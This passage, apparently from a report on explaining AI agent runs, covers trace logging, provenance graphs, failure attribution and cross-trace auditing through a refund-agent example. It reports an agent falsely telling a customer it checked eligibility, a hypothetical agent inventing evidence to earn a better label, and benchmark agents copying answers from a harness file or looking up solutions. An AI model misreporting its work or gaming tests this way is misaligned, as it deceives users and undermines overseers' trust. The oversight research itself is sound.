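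A more capable model may be able to do the same sums without writing them down, so the investigator has to test each model separately. Even when a model needs its written reasoning, that reasoning explains only the part of the action it was needed for. The sums explain why $15 went to the second card, but not why the agent decided to give a refund.

Reasoning that the agent wrote before acting but may not have needed is weaker evidence. Researchers have tested whether such reasoning influences the action by cutting it short, adding mistakes or rewording it. For step 4, suppose the agent had written "the kettle arrived damaged, so the exception applies". An investigator could change this to "the exception requires a photo, and there isn't one" and rerun the step many times. If the agent refunds just as often, the sentence didn't control the refund. It might still be accurate, because the same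 internal process could have produced both the sentence and the refund. Esakkiraja and colleagues' early predictions of tool calls don't rule this out, since reasoning can correctly describe a decision that existed before the reasoning started. Evidence that the sentence is accurate would have to come from changing the circumstances, as in the counterfactual test, or from the network itself.

An account requested afterwards ranks last because it can't have contributed to the action, but it could still be accurate. When a language model answers a question in the same conversation, its network can draw on many of the internal states it computed during the earlier steps, which gives it a better source of information than the split-brain patient had. But Claude 3.5 Haiku also explained its sum in the same conversation, and its explanation was wrong. If a program has since shortened the history,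 or a different model answers the question, those states are no longer available. An overseer can still use a requested account as a lead. If the agent says that it accepted the customer's word about the damage, the overseer can test this by changing what the customer said.

The agent's message at step 5 of the kettle trace, "I've checked that you are eligible", also came after the refund, and nobody asked for it. It was meant to inform and reassure the customer, so training could favour such messages simply because customers respond well to them. The message partly matches the trace, since the agent looked up the refund policy at step 3. Agreement with the record, whether or not an account identifies the causes, is a weaker property called trace-faithfulness. The claim that the customer is eligible is not even trace-faithful, because there was no photo.

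A supervisor can test the agent's statement "I've checked that you are eligible" by making the policy lookup at step 3 return an error, so that the agent has no rules to check. If the agent issues the refund and still makes the statement, it is a stock phrase, and the supervisor should give it no weight in other runs either. If the agent writes that it couldn't check, the statement at least depends on whether a check took place. The supervisor would still need to change the policy's content to learn whether the check affected the refund.

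## What must be recorded before a run can be explained?

To rerun the kettle refund with a failed policy lookup, a supervisor needs a copy of what was in the agent's context at the time. Simpler questions also depend on what the company saved. The five-step trace doesn't record which version of the model issued the refund or whether a manager approved it, and an investigator may be unable to find out later.

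### What a usable record contains

Each item in this table helps to answer a different question about step 4, the refund without a photo.

| Item | Question that nobody can answer without it |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions | Had the company told the agent to take customers' word for damage to cheap items? |
| Model version and settings | Would the same agent do this again, or did a recent update change its behaviour? |
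| Tools available | Did the agent have any way to receive a photo? |
| Arguments and outputs of each call | Did the policy lookup return the current rules or an old version? |
| Memory reads and writes | Did the agent rely on a note from an earlier conversation? |
| Permissions | Could the agent issue a $40 refund on its own authority? |
| Errors | Did it try to request a photo and fail? |
| Human approvals | Did a manager waive the photo? |
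| Timestamps | Did the agent read the rules before or after the company changed them? |

A missing item can lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the customer had sent a photo the week before, and the agent had saved a note about it. If the record omits the agent's memory read, the refund looks careless, even though the agent followed the rules and didn't need to ask for a photo at step 4. A missing approval can mislead in the same way, because a manager who waives the photo requirement takes over responsibility for that decision from the agent.

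To rerun the step, the investigator needs the exact prompt, which may differ from the saved conversation if the program has shortened the history, as Codex does. The shop's database must also be in its earlier state, and the developer must still offer the same version of the model. A company that expects to run such tests has to save the prompt and the database state in advance.

In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose a standard bundle of evidence for each run, which they call a Minimal Explanation Packet. It contains a summary of the plan, the inputs and outputs of tools, hashes of the evidence, and information about policies and fairness. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and in practice any edit to the document changes the code. An auditor could use one to check that the refund policy on file is the text the agent read. Raza and colleagues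 leave testing the packet, in deployed systems or with users, to future work.

### Spans and parent links

Most monitoring software organises a log into spans. A span records one operation, with a name, a start and end time, an identifier and a set of labelled fields. It usually also holds the identifier of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises these records, has been extending its standard to AI.

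OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span for a whole agent run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds spans for calls to a model, document searches and tool calls. With the model calls left out and some invented times, the kettle run might look like this:

| Span | Parent | Operation | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
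| A | None | Run the refund agent | 0–12 |
| B | A | Tool call: look up customer | 1–2 |
| C | A | Tool call: look up order | 3–4 |
| D | A | Tool call: read refund policy | 5–6 |
| E | A | Tool call: issue refund | 8–9 |

Every tool call here has the same parent. The link from E to A shows that the refund happened during this run, but no link shows whether the refund used anything from the order or the policy.

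The fields for a run include the agent's version, the model requested, the model that responded, and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. They also include a random seed, but requests with the same seed are only "more likely" to give the same result. Logging the seed therefore may not be enough to establish whether this refund depended on the exception for damage.

The most useful fields for explaining a refund are recorded only if the company opts in: instructions, messages, tool definitions, and the arguments and results of tool calls. A default log of step 4 would contain the tool's name, the time and any error, but not the amount, the order or the customer's complaint. From the default entry for step 3, an auditor couldn't even tell that the company had a rule about photos. Companies that want the content can put it in the spans, or store it separately and put references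 in the spans. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems with sensitive data or large volumes.

In April 2026, the fields listed for agent runs and tool calls did not include any for permissions or human approvals, and memory writes had no span type of their own. A company could add its own fields, but another company's software might not recognise them.

These conventions are still unfinished. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project moved all its generative-AI conventions to a separate repository in June, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* now directs readers there. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the new repository labelled them "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. The summaries of later editions in *OpenTelemetry News*, up to October, mention no stable version either.

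Software that is said to follow the conventions doesn't always do so. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, May 2026) reviewed more than a dozen tools and frameworks. One of them, OpenLIT, recorded tool calls as fields on the parent span instead of giving each its own span. Others renamed standard fields. When names don't match, a dashboard may show zeros without reporting an error, so a supervisor could easily mistake missing data for an inactive agent. Groves is an engineer at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, and his ranking is informal, but his advice to inspect the raw output is easy to follow.

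### The refund as a provenance graph

Provenance is the record of which inputs, tool outputs and earlier steps an action or claim depended on. A graph can represent it, with actions and pieces of data as points and the relations between them as arrows. Suppose the tool calls in the kettle run had these arguments:

| Action | Data in its arguments | Source of the data | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
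| 1. Look up customer | Email address | Customer's message | Account number |
| 2. Look up order | Account number | Step 1 | Order number, price, delivery date |
| 3. Read refund policy | None | None | Policy text |
| 4. Issue refund | Order number and $40 | Step 2 | Confirmation |
| | Reason: "damaged" | Customer's message | |

The graph has no arrow from the policy text to the refund's arguments. The order number and amount came from step 2, and the word "damaged" came from the customer's message, before any tool call. The chronological log makes it look as though the policy led to the refund, because the agent read the policy immediately before issuing the refund. An auditor who wants to know what the refund was based on should start with the customer's message.

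Despite the missing arrow, the policy could have affected whether the agent issued a refund at all. It supplied none of the values, but its text was in the context when the model chose step 4. A graph therefore needs more than one kind of arrow.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of research on tracing what agents do, propose nine kinds. They distinguish evidence units, which are pieces of content such as a message, a policy or a tool's output, from execution units, which are events such as a tool call or a memory read. A tool call is an event, so it is an execution unit, while the result it returns is an evidence unit. The nine relations connect these units:

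| Relation | Example from the refund | How to establish it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | The model had the policy text as input when it chose step 4 | Software logs it |
| Generate | The order lookup returned the order record | Software logs it |
| Update | A new version of a saved note replaces the old one | Software logs it if the memory store keeps versions |
| Derive | The $40 in the refund request came from the order record | Compare the two contents |
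| Trigger | The customer's message started the run | Software logs it if messages start runs automatically; otherwise rerun |
| Depend-on | The agent would not have refunded without the exception | Rerun without it, or track how information flows |
| Support | A photo of the broken kettle would justify the refund | Read both |
| Contradict | A photo of an intact kettle would conflict with the customer's report | Read both |
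| Invalidate | A newer policy makes the one the agent read unusable | Read both, and know which has authority and when |

At step 4, "use" is the only relation that certainly holds between the policy and the refund. The refund was not derived from the policy, because no value came from it. The policy doesn't support the refund either, because the exception requires a photo. A counterfactual test is needed to tell whether the refund depended on the policy.

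Wang and colleagues also want each arrow labelled to show where it came from. The software that runs the agent can record some arrows directly. A person or another model has to infer others, and the agent itself declares others, for example by citing a source. They consider declared arrows the weakest. "I've checked that you are eligible" and a sentence in the chain of thought such as "the exception applies, so I'll refund" would both be declared arrows. Without these labels, a reader could mistake the agent's claim for something the software observed.

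The survey argues against trying to get better explanations by logging every word the model generates, because no amount of detail establishes what the refund would have been under a different policy, or whether the policy justified it. Wang and colleagues would keep logging at the level of steps and spend the rest of the budget on ways to replay runs and on a consistent procedure for judging support. That seems right for the refund, since we would learn more about step 4 from ten reruns with the exception deleted than from a complete list of the words the model generated.

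The nine relations are a way to organise a field, and nobody has yet shown that labelling runs with them helps an auditor. The survey covers 71 works, 17 of them preprints without peer review, found by following citations from 15 starting points. No second coder independently checked the judgements made in the survey. None of the benchmarks it catalogues tests the whole chain from sources through tool calls and memory to the final claim.

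### AgentTrails

Few existing logs contain provenance arrows. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, describe a prototype that reconstructs them from an ordinary log after the run. It looks for identifying strings in each output, such as file names, web addresses and record numbers, and checks whether a later call refers to them. In symbols, it draws an arrow from output e_j to a later call c_i if

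K(e_j) ∩ refs(c_i) ≠ ∅, with j < i

Here K(e_j) is the set of identifying strings in the output, and refs(c_i) is the set of strings that the later call's arguments refer to. The condition holds when the two sets share at least one string. In the kettle run, the order number appears in both the output of step 2 and the arguments of step 4, so the prototype would draw that arrow.

Weaker matches, such as a shared value or search term, become candidates. The number 40 might match by coincidence if the policy also mentioned a $40 delivery charge. A language model then reviews the draft graph and proposes edits. The program rejects any edits that refer to nonexistent points, reverse the order of time or break the graph's format. Exact matches, candidates and the language model's edits remain distinguishable in the graph, so a reader can discount the less certain ones.

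This approach suits data analysis, where files and tables pass from one tool to the next. It is less suited to rules, because if the agent read the exception and decided that it applied, the refund request may contain nothing from the policy. The language model might still propose an arrow between them, on the assumption that a sensible agent would follow the policy. The same assumption led GPT-4 to misread the rescue agents.

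AgentTrails can also align several runs in one graph. It describes each tool call by features such as the tool's name, the structure of its inputs and outputs, and what came before it, then computes a similarity score for each pair of calls:

S = Σ_m w_m s_m

Each s_m measures how alike the two calls are on one feature, from 0 to 1, and the weights w_m add up to 1. Calls that are similar enough become a single point, and each merged arrow lists the runs it came from.

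Suppose an agent makes two refund calls, one after the customer sent a photo and one without a photo. Their similarity scores are 1 for the tool's name, 1 for inputs and outputs, and 0.2 for what came before. Weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.06 = 0.76, whereas weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 give 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.12 = 0.52. With a cut-off of 0.7, the first set of weights merges the two refunds and the second keeps them apart. The supervisor cares about this difference between the refunds, and Wu and colleagues say the weights still need principled tuning.

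The problem can still be visible after runs are merged. If refund requests include the photo's file name, the merged graph would contain an arrow from "photo received" to "refund issued" and list the runs that support it. The kettle run would be missing from that list. The policy graphs of the Overcooked agents also combined many runs, but they counted how often one situation followed another, while AgentTrails aims to show which outputs were used in which later calls.

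The evidence for AgentTrails is mainly two demonstrations so far. In a physics task, the reconstructed graph showed several quantities feeding into the calculation of one constant, which the agent then used to calculate the energies of two states. In a genetics task, Wu and colleagues compared the three highest-scoring runs. The best one took a direct route from the data to the result, while the other two made extra calls that led away from it. Wu and colleagues also marked 234 correct arrows by hand in ten runs. They call the preliminary results against these promising but give no accuracy figures. They haven't assessed how well the method handles very long runs or large collections. It is also unknown whether it works on customer-service logs, where much of what matters is in conversation.

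### What a complete log leaves out

Even a log with every item in the first table records only the model's inputs and outputs, including any chain of thought. Wang and colleagues note that a model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a remembered item it never mentions.

With agents like Codex, the company can log only a summary of the chain of thought. An overseer who compares that summary with the agent's actions could miss a consideration that the summary left out.

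Keeping everything creates privacy and storage problems. A refund conversation may contain an address, payment details and photos of someone's kitchen. Long prompts are expensive to store, particularly if the program saves the entire context again for every call. OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default, citing storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules. A company can reduce the cost by storing each document once and referring to it afterwards. It can also keep full records only for consequential actions, but it has to choose those actions before it knows which ones will go wrong.

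A record that the agent can alter is weak evidence of what the agent did. None of the monitoring systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed is described as protecting its log against later changes, so an outside auditor has to trust whoever holds the log.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires some logging for systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness would usually be in that class, but a shop's refund agent almost certainly would not. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

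| Article | Duty |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | The provider must build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events relevant to detecting risks and monitoring its operation. |
| 13 | The provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Where relevant, the instructions must cover how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and any features that help to explain the output. |
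| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it. |
| 19 | The provider must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise. |
| 26 | The deployer must assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep the logs under its own control for the same minimum period. It must also inform people when certain systems make or assist decisions about them. |
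| 86 | If a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must on request explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. |

Most of these duties don't apply yet. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety checks, such as lifts. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other five, but it depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before December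 2027.

None of the six articles requires an agent to deliberate, to write a chain of thought or to have a reason for each action. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. For other systems, it specifies what the logs must be useful for but doesn't list prompts, tool arguments or reasoning text. A provider might therefore be able to comply with a log that has too little detail to explain a single tool call.

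Article 86 comes closest to requiring reasons, but it concerns the deployer's decision. Suppose a bank refuses a loan after an agent recommends refusal. The bank could explain that the agent prepared an assessment, that a member of staff accepted it, and that the main elements were low income and two missed payments. That might well satisfy the article even if nobody had tested whether those facts caused the recommendation. If the agent had responded to the applicant's postcode instead, the applicant could argue that the bank had named the wrong elements. The argument seems good, but the applicant would need evidence about the agent's behaviour, and Article 86 doesn't require the bank to run the tests that would produce it.

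## How can a long execution log be turned into an explanation?

An overseer can read the five steps of the kettle trace in a minute, but a coding agent may take several hundred steps. A person or program has to shorten such a log without losing what the overseer needs to check. The best-known explainable AI tools are little help with this because researchers designed them for models that make a single prediction.

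### Why feature attribution doesn't suit whole runs

Feature attribution scores each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to the output. LIME, one popular method, makes many small changes to an input and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP, another, compares a prediction with the model's average prediction and divides the difference among the features. For a model that adds up weighted, independent features, the SHAP score of feature j is

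φ_j = w_j (x_j − m_j)

where w_j is the feature's weight, x_j its value in this case and m_j its average value. Suppose a classifier sorts job adverts into IT and non-IT, gives the word "software" a weight of 2, and sees that word in 30% of adverts. An advert that contains it gets 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4 points towards IT.

Chaduvula and colleagues tested attribution on real job adverts by altering the inputs and checking whether the ranking of the words stayed the same. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, a simple word-frequency model scored 0.86 and a small neural network 0.61. A method could give the same wrong ranking every time, but ranking words is at least a sensible way to explain how a model classified an advert.

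Attribution scores for a single step usually don't explain an agent's run. In step 4 of the kettle trace, the agent refunded $40 without a photo, and attribution scores might show that the policy text made a refund more likely. But the policy text was in the context only because the agent had looked it up at step 3, so we would have to explain that choice too. Many failures are also mismatches between distant steps, as when an agent reads at step 12 that an order has shipped but tries to cancel it at step 60. Attribution at step 60 would at most show that the shipping record had little influence, and only someone who already suspected that record would look for its low score among thousands of others.

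Chaduvula and colleagues therefore labelled whole runs. They used Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, to have GPT-5 read each trace and mark whether the agent had broken any of six behavioural rules, which included choosing suitable tools, recovering from errors and tracking the state of the task consistently. GPT-5 was not told whether the run had succeeded. In 50 runs on τ-bench's airline tasks, it marked inconsistent state tracking in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with the problem succeeded 37.5% of the time, and runs without it 73.5%.

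This is an association between a model's labels and the outcome, and the evidence for it is thin. The percentages match 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. A gap of that size would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and the team compared six labels, which makes a chance finding more likely. Difficult tasks may also cause both inconsistency and failure, or signs that a run was going badly may have made GPT-5 more likely to mark faults in it. In the same 50 runs, GPT-5 marked incorrect use of tools more often in successes (45%) than in failures (32%), although misusing tools is unlikely to help. On AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, inconsistent tracking was slightly less common in failures, but only 2 of those 33 runs succeeded.

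The experiment also did not test attribution on an agent's decisions. Chaduvula and colleagues trained a small model to predict success from the six labels and applied SHAP to it. The resulting scores explain that model's predictions, not why a particular run failed. The case against attribution therefore rests mainly on the argument about distant steps, which is strong enough without the experiment.

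### Checking a trace one requirement at a time

A label for a whole run still doesn't explain individual steps. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that goes through the steps in order and compares what the agent did with what the trace supports before producing a summary.

1. **Normalise the log.** A program converts the log into a standard sequence of steps. Each entry has a type, such as tool output, error or reflection (the agent's comments on its own progress), which keeps the agent's text apart from what its tools returned.
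2. **Split the goal into requirements.** A language model breaks the user's request into small conditions that someone could check separately.
3. **Record the agent's commitment.** At each step, a language model judges whether the agent's next action treats each requirement as settled.
4. **Record the evidence.** The model lists internal evidence, which comes from the agent's own text, and external evidence, which comes from its tools. Each item needs a pointer to a place in the trace. A program discards items whose pointers lead nowhere or to the wrong kind of source.
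5. **Assign a label.** A fixed table turns the results into one of eight labels.
6. **Write the narrative.** A language model puts the finished report into prose. It doesn't see the log and may mention only what the report contains.

In symbols, the label for requirement r at step t is

γ_t(r) = f(β_t(r), ε_t^int(r), ε_t^ext(r))

Here β is 1 if the next action treats the requirement as settled, and the two ε values are 1 if there is internal and external evidence for it. Three yes-or-no values give 2³ = 8 combinations. For the requirement "damage is shown in a photo", they look like this:

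| Next action | Agent's own text mentions a photo of the damage | A tool returned such a photo | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund | Yes | Yes | Fully Grounded |
| Refund | Yes | No | Self Grounded |
| Refund | No | Yes | Externally Grounded |
| Ask for a photo | No | No | Genuine Gap |
| Refund | No | No | Ungrounded |
| Ask for a photo | Yes | No | Missed Internal Evidence |
| Ask for a photo | No | Yes | Missed External Evidence |
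| Ask for a photo | Yes | Yes | Missed Recognition |

Vineis and colleagues call the first four combinations concordant, because the behaviour matches the available evidence, and the last four mismatches.

In the kettle trace, the agent issued the refund as if the photo requirement were settled, but there is no evidence of either kind, so the label is "Ungrounded". The narrative might then read: "The agent read the refund policy and issued the refund. Nothing in the run shows a photo of the damage." A supervisor could check both sentences in seconds, which makes them much better than "I've checked that you are eligible".

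Suppose that just before the refund the agent had written "the customer's photo shows the damage", although nobody had sent a photo. The label becomes "Self Grounded", which is concordant. The method can optionally test whether the cited text implies the requirement, but this sentence would pass because it does. An agent that invents a photo therefore gets a better label than one that skips the check, though most supervisors would think the invention worse.

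The scheme has this flaw because it tests whether an action fits the trace, and the agent writes part of the trace. The agent's own reasoning is the right kind of evidence for whether 34 days is more than 30, but it can't establish that a customer sent a photo. One fix would be to mark in advance which requirements need external evidence, and to count "Self Grounded" as a mismatch for those. Without this change, a supervisor who reads only the mismatches will miss the invented photo. Developers should also be wary of rewarding agents for concordant labels, since an agent could easily earn one by writing down a false claim.

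The label "ungrounded" is useful for judging whether the refund was justified, but it doesn't explain why the agent gave the refund. An agent that takes the customer's word and one that refunds after every policy lookup would both get this label, and we would still need a counterfactual test to tell them apart.

Vineis and colleagues drew up the full list of requirements from the user's request before looking at the steps, and a list made that way would omit the photo requirement. The customer asked only for a refund, and the rule about photos came from the policy that the agent read at step 3. The report could therefore present the refund as a success. The design allows the list to grow during a run. A company that wants to check its agents against its own rules would need to use that option or add the rules to the goal.

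### How the reports compare with direct prompting

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, and HotpotQA, where each answer combines facts from several documents. They generated traces with two agents of their own and took another 116 from a public dataset introduced in *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). For comparison, they had the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fill in the whole report in a single response or write a narrative straight from the log. The step-by-step method produced a narrative for every trace, but writing straight from the log failed for 99 traces even after 20 attempts each, partly because some logs were too long for the model.

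For 32 traces from 12 questions, a human annotator built a reference report from the log. A generated report's score is the share of the annotator's entries that it reproduced without any error:

score = entries matched / entries in the reference

The step-by-step reports averaged 0.816 and the single-response reports 0.061. The metric is very strict, because an entry must get roughly five parts right: the presence of the requirement, the agent's commitment, the evidence with its pointer, the label, and the change since the previous step. If errors in these were independent, a report that got each part right 57% of the time would score 0.57⁵ ≈ 0.06, and one that got each right 96% of the time would score about 0.82. So the single-response reports were bad, but their score probably doesn't mean that 94% of their content was wrong. The step-by-step reports did worst on the traces from TRAIL,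 where they scored 0.644. Those traces mostly record the agent's reasoning and contain no explicit tool calls.

The human ratings are easier to interpret. People judged 46% of the directly prompted narratives unfaithful to the trace. They rated 31% of them positively overall, compared with 97% of the narratives from the full method. Yet they judged that 73% of the directly prompted narratives covered the essentials, so apparent completeness was a poor guide to accuracy.

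Vineis and colleagues also gave the single-response reports to the same constrained narrator. People found 90% of the narratives faithful to the report, but gave only 55% a positive rating overall. The narratives repeated errors from the reports. An auditor who checks a narrative only against its report would miss those errors, so some of the checking has to be done against the log.

An AI judge made the same comparisons on a larger scale, but it was far more lenient than people were. Among 23 direct narratives rated by both, the judge rated 83% positively overall and people rated 22% positively. The judge gave positive ratings to 15 of the 18 that people had rated negatively. It was more useful when it could compare a narrative with the step-by-step report. It then flagged 14 of the 16 narratives that people had found unfaithful to the trace, though the reported figures imply that it also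 flagged 20 of the 70 that people had accepted. Using the judge this way is reasonable for choosing which narratives a person should read, provided the step-by-step report is accurate.

Twelve questions is a small sample, and one inexpensive model did all the writing. A stronger model might produce much better narratives directly from the log. Question answering also suits the method because most of the requirements are in the question, whereas a refund or a code change has to follow rules that the user never mentions. All these scores measure trace-faithfulness, so even a report with a perfect score could leave out what caused an action.

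### Finding the step where a run went wrong

When a run fails, overseers often want to know which step to blame. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give this a counterfactual definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ^(t) be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(t)) = 0

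If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is treated as the decisive one. Suppose we count the kettle run as a failure because the refund broke the rules. The message at step 5 is misleading, but correcting it would leave the improper refund in place. Having the agent ask for a photo at step 4 would prevent the failure, so step 4 is decisive.

A problem with this definition is that the steps after t also change "to ensure correctness". Suppose an agent misspells a search at step 2, fixes it at step 3 and makes a fatal error at step 9. If we correct step 2 and then make everything after it correct, the run succeeds, so the harmless misspelling would count as the cause of the failure if we read the definition literally. A stricter test would correct one step and let the agent continue by itself. Because agents' choices are partly random, the result would be a change in the chance of success,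 perhaps from 20% to 70%, and several steps might be partly responsible for the failure.

Zhang and colleagues had three experts read 184 logs of failed runs from multi-agent systems and mark the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. This took the experts about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The resulting dataset, Who&When, is still a standard test.

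Language models did badly on it at first. GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read a whole log at once. It found the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time. For logs of more than 90 steps, its accuracy on steps was close to zero. In TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues set the harder task of finding and classifying every error in a trace. Their annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right for 18% of errors in question-answering traces and 5% in coding traces. The longest traces didn't fit into some models' context.

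A model can name the agent responsible for a failure and still explain the failure wrongly, because identifying the right step is much harder. In the hand-built system in Who&When, a typical run involves five or six agents, some of which act many times. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, reading whole logs from this system, named the right agent in 59.8% of cases and the right step in 6.9%. A developer who relied on these answers would often repair the right agent but base the repair on the wrong step.

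Newer methods do better, mostly by structuring the search. *FALAT* (2026) describes one that follows the dependencies between steps. On Who&When, this method found the exact step in 46.0% of runs from automatically generated systems (each run has at most ten steps) and 29.1% of runs from the hand-built system. The best single model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4, found it in 38.8% and 18.9%. On runs from the hand-built system, the method's answer was within five steps of the correct one 53.4% of the time.

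*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) presents another method and tests it on customer service, coding and household tasks. The method picked the decisive step or one of the three steps before it in 50.2% of cases, and a step within five of it in either direction in 72.8%. The first range matters for a program meant to stop an agent before it does damage, since a late warning would be useless, while the wider range is enough for a person reading the log afterwards, who can start slightly early or late. Asking the same model directly 40 times and taking the majority answer used slightly more computation than the method but found the exact step only 29.6% of the time, so the method's advantage doesn't come from extra computation alone.

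Such a window is more useful in longer runs. Eleven steps out of 20 is more than half the log, but eleven out of 250 would save an overseer a great deal of reading. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) collects longer runs, with a median length of 51 to 257.5 steps depending on the source. The root cause typically lies 24 to 186 steps before the end, so an overseer who reads back only a short way from the visible failure will often miss it.

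A high score can also come from quirks of the test. Wang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, builds a graph of the dependencies between steps, works back from the visible error, and ranks the candidates without using a language model:

score = 0.70 × position + 0.20 × structure + 0.05 × content + 0.03 × flow + 0.02 × confidence

Position covers where a step falls in the run and how far it is from the error, and structure covers its connections in the graph. The other terms cover features such as the word "error", a handover between agents and hedged language. On 550 artificial failures, this method ranked the right step first 94.9% of the time. GPT-4 did so 68.5% of the time, and it tended to pick the step where the error became visible.

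The position features alone reached 87.3%, however, and the graph's structure alone reached 34.5%. Wang planted 60% of the bugs at steps 2 and 3 of runs that were 8 to 15 steps long. Always guessing the same step would be right at most 60% of the time, so the position features probably reflect some other regularity in how the program generated the runs, such as a typical distance between bug and error. We can't expect that regularity in real logs. Wang argues that early mistakes matter more because later steps build on them, which may be true but doesn't explain the 87.3%.

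*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confound in this line of research, and reports scores as gains over a guess based on position. If always choosing step 3 would be right 35% of the time, a method that scores 40% is only five points better than that guess. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) addresses the confound with a benchmark, Traverse, made up of real failures whose first mistakes occur at varied positions, along with runs that contain no mistake. Including these runs matters for oversight, because a method that always selects a faulty step will report mistakes by agents that made none.

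A failure may also have more than one cause. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that 1,890 of 2,790 runs by research agents (67.7%) contained at least one error that could be tied to a particular stretch of the trace. When errors are this common, some will be harmless and others will do damage only in combination. Even correctly locating an error doesn't explain why the agent made it.

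### Finding patterns across many runs

Verdicts that are unreliable for single runs can still be informative when added up over many runs. When Zhang and colleagues totalled GPT-4o's verdicts over all the runs of the hand-built system, every method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. This works if the mistaken verdicts are scattered across agents. If a judge consistently blamed the agent with the longest messages, the total would still be wrong, however many runs were included.

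Stored runs can also replace some reruns. Suppose a shop has 5,000 refund conversations, and the policy lookup returned an error in 40 of them. If the agent issued a refund in 33 of those 40, it evidently doesn't need to read the policy before it issues a refund. This is weaker evidence than a deliberate test, since whatever broke the lookup may have changed something else, but it takes little work and involves real customers. Tools such as Docent make such comparisons practical by using a language model to label every run for the features of interest. Any errors in the labels carry over into the comparisons. Docent also offers little support for automatically changing a run and testing the result, as Chaduvula and colleagues point out, so an investigator has to confirm a suspected cause by other means.

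*TraceSIR* (2026) combines the two levels with a system of language-model agents that shortens each trace to a standard format, diagnoses its problems, and writes a report on patterns across cases. The report assumes a moderate number of runs, and very large collections would need a further way to summarise the summaries.

Some problems can't be seen in any single run. If ten customers claimed refunds with the same photo of a broken kettle, each refund would look legitimate until the runs were compared. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, uses the term "witness" for a set of runs that together show a violation. Their system, Meerkat, first groups similar traces into nested clusters. It then gives an AI agent the traces, the clusters and a rule in ordinary language. The agent chooses which clusters to examine, compares traces within and between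 them, and returns the suspected witnesses and a score for each trace.

Stein and colleagues used Meerkat to examine 364 traces from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out at a computer's command line. The traces came from the submission that led the public ranking in March 2026, with a pass rate of 81.8%. Stein and colleagues found that the software around the model had been giving it answers in a file of instructions. In one trace, the agent reads the expected answer in this file, copies it into its result, and then checks the result against the same file. When they replaced the results of runs that mentioned the file with those of the next-best submission using the same model, the pass rate fell to 71.7%, which would put the submission in 14th place.

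This is a good example of an explanation that an overseer can check, because anyone with the trace can confirm that the answer appears word for word in the file before it appears in the agent's result. It also explains much more than a single run could, because a correct answer looks like competence until someone notices where it came from. However, the exact answers were clearly present for only two tasks, and the 71.7% estimate assumes that the file made the difference wherever a trace mentioned it. Rerunning the tasks without the file would show whether it did.

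On CyBench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, about four times as many as earlier audits had suggested. The cheating included looking up published solutions. Stein and colleagues confirmed the 16 cases by hand, but nobody has checked all the other runs, so the true number could be higher.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. One difficult test scattered a few harmful requests among hundreds of innocent ones. Meerkat ranked the harmful traces better than chance in only 10% of attempts at its lowest reasoning effort, and in 50% at its highest, which used 13 times as much reasoning text. People who know how such a search works can also disguise their traces to avoid it. An auditor who runs the search once and finds no violation should therefore run it again and read a random sample of the traces it did not flag.

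## Do these explanations help people oversee agents?

A manager with ten seconds to approve a $40 refund needs a different explanation from an investigator with a week to find out why a thousand refunds broke the rules. An explanation that helps one may be useless to the other, so the evidence has to be judged separately for each job.

### Four oversight jobs

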